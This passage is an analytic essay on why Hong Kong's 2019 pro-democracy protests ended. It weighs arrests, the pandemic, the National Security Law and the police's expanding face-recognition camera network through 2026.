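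Some arrests came long after the event, which gave people reason to worry about footage even after they had got home. Marco, an airline flight controller, was in a group that tried to defend passengers when a mob in white shirts attacked people at Yuen Long station on 21 July 2019. Police arrested him 13 months later, and he eventually received 31 months in prison for rioting. Kern does not say how police identified him.

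Prosecutions went well beyond rioting. The Georgetown Center for Asian Law's *Hong Kong justice system weaponized to crack down on 2019 protest movement* summarises a study of 1,615 protest cases that ended between June 2019 and July 2021. Three-quarters led to a conviction, and 71.5 per cent of those convicted received custodial sentences, compared with 32.7 per cent after the Umbrella Movement. The 2019 protests were more violent, which could explain part of the difference, but sentences were also harsher for the same type of offence, such as unlawful assembly or obstructing police. The centre concludes that the government manipulated the justice system to deter future protest, though the figures are stronger evidence of severe sentencing than of that motive.

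All these numbers describe people whom police had already arrested. Someone whose mask worked, and who got home, does not appear in them.

### Could surveillance have mattered anyway?

The trials can't rule out secret use of face recognition. Police might use a match to learn a suspect's name, then search the person's home and build a case from what they find there, without ever needing to mention the software in court. Such suspicion is reasonable when police have the tool and nobody outside the force can check how they use it, but it is not evidence that they used it often.

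Surveillance could also have kept people at home without identifying anyone. Protesters' masks, spare train tickets and foil-wrapped identity cards show that they feared being identified, but the people who took these precautions still went out. Surveys carried out at protests would have missed anyone too frightened to go, so it is hard to know how many people stayed away for this reason.

The best evidence that face recognition can suppress protest comes from mainland China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, and found that local governments bought more face recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

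It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because governments buy more where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually favours protest was followed by less unrest in places that had already invested more in face recognition. The method is indirect, and those places may also have policed protests more heavily in other ways.

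Hong Kong in 2019 also had far less camera surveillance than mainland cities. Comparitech, a technology research company, estimated in 2023 that mainland cities had about 439 cameras for every 1,000 people and Hong Kong about seven, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong to install 2000 more CCTV cameras in 2024* (2024). Such estimates are rough, but the gap is about sixtyfold. The mainland study makes it plausible that a dense, established system deters protest, but it does not show that a few dozen lampposts and an undisclosed police program did so in Hong Kong.

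### Face recognition since 2024

Hong Kong has since been building a system much closer to the one protesters feared. Police began installing a camera network called SmartView in 2024, and the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security first among its purposes. The network had about 5,000 cameras by February 2026, when the government was preparing to ask for HK$4 billion to expand it (TVB News' *Security Bureau seeks $4bn from LegCo to install 60k surveillance cameras citywide* (2026)). By November it had more than 10,000, and about 60,000 were planned by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026).

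Police switched on face recognition across the camera network on 16 November 2026. The news agency AFP reports in *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (Blick, 2026) that police credit the cameras with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests since 2024. Those results came before face recognition was switched on, so they don't show how much it adds.

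An officer of at least inspector rank must authorise each use, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). Police told the *Global Times* that only a small number of trained officers have access, the system logs every operation and officers review whatever it flags. Zhao (2026) writes that police will keep footage for up to 31 days and face recognition data for up to 180, in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*. These assurances come from the police, who also authorise their own use of the system. In 2025 the city's privacy watchdog would not say whether the government had consulted it about the expansion, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*.

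Police are also connecting the metro operator's cameras and plan to add those in shopping malls. In 2019 protesters gathered in malls and changed out of their black clothes in a metro station. With cameras in both places on one searchable network, police would have a better chance of tracking someone who changed clothes.

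## How far do arrests, the pandemic and the National Security Law explain the end of the protests?

Hong Kong had gone more than six years without a large pro-democracy protest when police switched on face recognition across their street cameras in November 2026. Street protests shrank sharply in early 2020, revived a little that May and June, and then did not recover. The initial decline and the later lack of protests may have had different causes.

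### When the protests shrank

Hong Kong had 528 protests between March 2019 and February 2020. They had begun to get smaller and more frequent by mid-August 2019, months before COVID-19 was known. This was partly because people turned to strikes, flash mobs and neighbourhood rallies.

ACLED (2020), a research organisation that records protests and political violence, counted 831 demonstrations in Hong Kong in the second half of 2019, up from 262 in the first half. About half of the 831 belonged directly to the movement, and roughly 39 per cent of those were violent. According to ACLED's *Disorder in East Asia* (2020), demonstrations peaked in October and November, fell abruptly in January 2020, stayed low until April and revived from May. The report links the January fall to the pandemic, but Hong Kong found its first cases only in the last ten days of that month.

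The size of the main protests tells more than their number:

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Police permission | Limit on public gatherings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2019 | March | Hundreds of thousands | Yes | None |
| 1 January 2020 | March | Hundreds of thousands | Yes, but cut short | None |
| 19 January 2020 | Rally in a park | Tens of thousands | Yes, but cut short | None |
| 24 May 2020 | Rally against the planned security law | Thousands | No | 8 people |
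| 4 June 2020 | Vigil for the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 | Tens of thousands | No | 8 people |
| 1 July 2020 | Anniversary of the handover to China | Thousands | No | 50 people |
| 1 October 2020 | China's National Day | Low hundreds | No | 4 people |

### Arrests

Police arrested 73 people in June 2019, 224 in July, 750 in August, 765 in September and 1,189 in October, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ18*, a written answer to a legislator. They arrested another 1,318 in the first two weeks of November. By then, only 644 of these 4,319 people had entered legal proceedings. Police had released 167 unconditionally and were still investigating the rest.

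The largest single blow came on 17 November, when police surrounded Polytechnic University. Protesters had built barricades there and stocked petrol bombs. The siege lasted until 29 November. Some people escaped, a few by sliding down ropes to waiting motorbikes, but most eventually gave themselves up. Police arrested more than 1,300 people on the campus and in the streets around it. They let under-18s go home after taking their details. Officers asked those who walked out for their names, including frontliners who had stayed anonymous for months.

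By January 2020 the number of arrests had reached 7,000, and Taylor and Zhao of AFP reported that protests had become much less frequent and much less fierce. "We've lost many braves," a 14-year-old demonstrator told them, using a local word for frontliners. Most of those arrested were probably not in prison then, but anyone on bail who protested again risked a second arrest, and police already had their name.

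Police also changed their tactics after Chris Tang took over the force in November. Officers began searching many people before rallies and shutting down approved events at the first sign of trouble. At one rally, officers waited inside an HSBC branch and seized protesters who started to vandalise it. One officer told Taylor and Zhao that the approach had worked tactically but that ending the crisis would take "a political solution".

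In December, police froze about HK$70 million held by Spark Alliance, a fund that helped arrested protesters, and accused people connected with it of money laundering. This must have hurt, but another fund, the 612 Humanitarian Relief Fund, had collected HK$113 million by the end of May 2020 and was still paying for protesters' lawyers and medical treatment.

Arrests therefore explain the decline in street fighting fairly well. They don't explain the end of the marches, because hundreds of thousands of people still turned out on 8 December and 1 January, after the siege. Before the pandemic, it was mainly the movement's violent wing that was fading.

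Some protesters had other reasons to hold back. Pro-democracy candidates had won the district elections of 24 November by a landslide, and one man told Taylor and Zhao that some people might feel they had earned "a little break". Another thought that fighting the police posed no threat to Beijing. Many were putting their effort into trade unions and boycotts of pro-government businesses. In surveys at protests, the share of people who boycotted these businesses or favoured sympathetic ones rose from about 80 per cent in October to 99 per cent in December.

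Riot convictions came too late to have ended the protests. In early 2020 protesters could fear long sentences, but courts had imposed hardly any. Hong Kong Free Press reports that by the end of May 2022 police had arrested 10,278 people over the protests and prosecuted 2,866 of them. Of the 839 people charged with rioting, courts had convicted only 149.

The same figures suggest that arrests did more to prevent the protests from returning. In 2022 more than 7,000 people had been arrested but not prosecuted, and police would not say whether they planned to charge any more of them. Of those arrested, 4,010 were students. People who could still be charged had good reason to avoid another protest, even years later.

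### The pandemic

SARS, caused by a related virus, killed 299 people in Hong Kong in 2003, and residents took the new coronavirus seriously from the start. Organisers suspended their demonstrations in early February 2020. The government did not ban public gatherings of more than four people until 29 March, so for almost two months people mostly stayed away by choice.

Some people kept protesting during the pandemic. *Hong Kong in 2020* (Frazier, 2020) describes protest and pandemic control as developing side by side and sometimes crossing. In February, for example, people demonstrated against the government's handling of the outbreak and in support of hospital workers who were striking to have the mainland border closed. Police also kept making arrests. According to eGlobal Travel Media (2020), a travel trade site, the first week of 2020 with negligible unrest came in mid-March. The site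 attributed this to mass arrests the week before and growing fear of the virus. The limits on gatherings had not yet begun.

Once the limits on group gatherings took effect, police could break up even a small, peaceful group and fine its members HK$2,000 each. The limit rose to eight people on 8 May and 50 on 19 June, then fell to four on 15 July and two on 29 July as infections rose again. It returned to four on 11 September.

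The pandemic also gave police a ground for refusing permission. Organisers must notify them of all but the smallest meetings and processions. The Hong Kong government has published these totals, which add up as follows:

| Year | Meetings and processions notified | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 931 | 884 | 47 |
| 2020 | 129 | 87 | 42 |
| 2021 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2022 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023 | 341 | 341 | 0 |

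The share of applications that police refused rose from 5 per cent in 2019 to 33 per cent in 2020, mainly because far fewer people applied. The number of refusals hardly changed. Some people were avoiding infection, and others presumably expected a refusal. The figures also cover charity walks and parades. In January 2023 the security secretary said that police had approved no protest rallies for three years because of health concerns (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

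Limits on public gatherings did not stop people from protesting in May and June 2020. Protesters had begun singing together in shopping malls in late April, according to Global Voices' *Taking Hong Kong's temperature* (2020). Thousands joined an illegal rally on 24 May, three days after news broke that Beijing would impose a security law. On 4 June, tens of thousands attended the Tiananmen vigil in Victoria Park and a dozen other districts, although police had banned it for the first time and gatherings were limited to eight people. Many people were still willing to protest if they had a strong enough reason and infections were low, but these crowds were far smaller than those on New Year's Day.

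The revival was weakening before the security law took effect. In late June, ACLED (2020) recorded fewer events than in earlier weeks and cited reports that the higher risk of arrest had slowed the demonstrations' momentum. The virus does not explain this decline well, because the government was relaxing its pandemic restrictions at the time.

### The National Security Law

China's national legislature passed the National Security Law on 30 June 2020 without any participation by Hong Kong residents, as the CECC's *Rapid Deterioration of Human Rights in Hong Kong* (2020) points out. The CECC is a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Secession need not involve force, and subversion can include seriously disrupting the government by "other unlawful means". Leading offenders face ten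 years to life in prison, while people with minor roles can receive up to three years.

The law also changed bail and trial procedures. Hong Kong courts normally presume that a defendant should get bail, but in a national security case a judge must refuse it unless there are sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not go on endangering national security. People charged under the new law could therefore expect to be held in custody until trial, which frontliners charged with rioting could usually expect to avoid. The city's leader chooses which judges can hear national security cases, and the justice secretary can rule out a jury.

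Police began making arrests under the law within a day. They had refused permission for a march on 1 July, citing COVID-19 and earlier violence, but thousands came anyway, according to Stratfor's *What to Make of Hong Kong’s First Protests Post-Security Law* (2020). Police arrested about 370 people, ten of them under the new law. One was Tong Ying-kit, who had driven a motorcycle into three officers while flying a flag with the slogan "Liberate Hong Kong, revolution of our times". In the first trial under the law, three judges sitting without a jury convicted him of terrorism and inciting secession. They sentenced him to nine years in prison, Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported. The incitement conviction concerned the slogan, which huge numbers of people had chanted in 2019.

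The protests then dwindled quickly. ACLED (2020) recorded only four pro-democracy demonstrations in the law's second week and took this as a sign that the law was deterring people. The timing supports that reading, because the pandemic limit on gatherings was still 50 people and the government did not tighten it until the following week. From mid-July, the effects of the law and the pandemic are much harder to separate. The government postponed September's legislative election by a year because of the pandemic, and when people protested on the original date, police arrested nearly 300. Only a few hundred people came out on 1 October, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2020). After organisers cancelled the New Year's Day march for the first time in a decade, Lam (2021) reported in *Hong Kong national security law and Covid-19* that activists blamed both the virus and the law.

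In 2021 the authorities prosecuted people who could have organised a revival. The previous July, opposition parties had held an unofficial primary to choose candidates for the postponed election. They hoped to win a majority, vote down the budget and so force the city's leader to resign. Prosecutors called this a conspiracy to commit subversion and charged 47 people. In November 2024, judges sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years in prison, after acquitting the other two.

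Organisations closed as well. The Civil Human Rights Front, which had called the largest marches of 2019, and the alliance behind the Tiananmen vigil both disbanded in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. *Apple Daily*, the largest pro-democracy newspaper, shut in June that year after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its money. *Awaiting Justice*, a 2026 Reuters investigation by Arranz, Bankova and colleagues, counts more than 60 civil society groups that have disbanded since the law took effect, many of which cited official pressure. Although a march in 2019 could happen without a leader, somebody still had to apply for permission, recruit marshals and accept liability, and few people with experience of this were left.

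China's Ministry of State Security reported 394 arrests for endangering national security, 208 prosecutions and 180 convictions as of early April 2026, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests*. Police had arrested more than three times as many people in the first two weeks of November 2019. The law must therefore have affected street protests mostly through the example it made of a few hundred people and the closure of their organisations.

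People charged under the National Security Law are usually refused bail and rarely acquitted. Arranz and colleagues found details of 238 cases, including sedition cases under other laws. Courts had sentenced 127 of the defendants to an average of more than three and a half years in prison and had acquitted five. At least 136 had applied for bail, and judges refused 80 per cent of them.

### Fear, fatigue or a change of mind

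Support for the protest movement also fell during 2020, from 58 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June and 44 per cent in August, according to polls by the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute for Reuters. Support for the movement's main demands, such as an inquiry into the police, fell between March and June but had partly recovered by August.

The partial recovery suggests that people were not simply adopting the government's view of the demands. Many may have been tired of disruption or decided that street protest had become too dangerous. Others may have grown wary of telling a pollster that they supported the movement, but still felt fairly safe saying they wanted an inquiry into the police. The polls can't show how much of the decline was due to fatigue and how much to fear. The first drop came before the law was in force, though Beijing had announced it by the time of the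 June poll.

The change in public opinion is much too small to explain the fall in turnout. Support for the protests fell by about a quarter between March and August 2020, while turnout fell from hundreds of thousands on New Year's Day to a few hundred on 1 October.

### After the pandemic rules ended

The government lifted its pandemic limits on gatherings in December 2022 and its mask requirement in March 2023. If the pandemic had been the main reason people stopped protesting, large protests should have resumed in 2023. Police received notice of 341 meetings and processions that year and refused none, but the Hong Kong government says these were mainly festival parades, charity walks and events to promote activities or express opinions.

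A rare protest took place in March 2023, against a land reclamation project and a rubbish-processing facility. All 80 participants had to wear numbered lanyards and walk with a security ribbon while police filmed them, according to ADN Chronicles. The mask ban still applied, so they had to show their faces. Police could match each face to a number, whereas a protester in 2019 could hide among thousands of people dressed in black.

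Some groups dropped planned protests before police could refuse them, so official figures record no refusal in these cases. In June 2022, national security police summoned volunteers from the League of Social Democrats, one of the last active pro-democracy groups, which then announced that it would not protest on 1 July (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). An activist named Chan said in an article carried by Nordot, a news platform, that groups hoping to press the government in public had come under heavy pressure and eventually dropped their applications. Tang has explained the lack of protests differently, telling the South China Morning Post that officials listen and respond to people, who probably prefer this to going out on the street.

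A fire in an apartment complex killed at least 168 people in November 2025 and created a new grievance. When Miles Kwan, a university student, started a petition for greater accountability, police detained him on suspicion of sedition before releasing him on bail, according to Arranz and colleagues.

Enforcement has continued to widen. The UK government (2026) counted 69 further national security arrests in 2025, despite earlier assurances that the law would affect only a "handful" of people. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the city's leader gained the power in 2026 to treat any crime as a national security case, and that police increasingly do not announce national security arrests. That November, Joshua Wong, a student leader of the Umbrella Movement and one of the 45 people sentenced over the primary, received another ten years in jail (Lau, 2026).

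Beijing and its supporters regard the National Security Law as indispensable. The Standard reports the security ministry's claim that the law gave Hong Kong a strong legal shield and made it one of the world's safest cities again. The law cannot have ended the worst of the violence, which had subsided by December 2019, six months before the law existed. Its supporters have a stronger argument that it kept the unrest from returning, since protests were reviving in May 2020 and did not revive after the pandemic.

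But the law has been applied well beyond violence. In September 2026 a court sentenced three organisers of the Tiananmen vigil, a candlelight gathering held for three decades, to between about five and seven years in prison for inciting subversion (Leung, 2026, *Hong Kong court sentences 3 Tiananmen vigil organizers to prison*). The court cited their demand to end one-party dictatorship.
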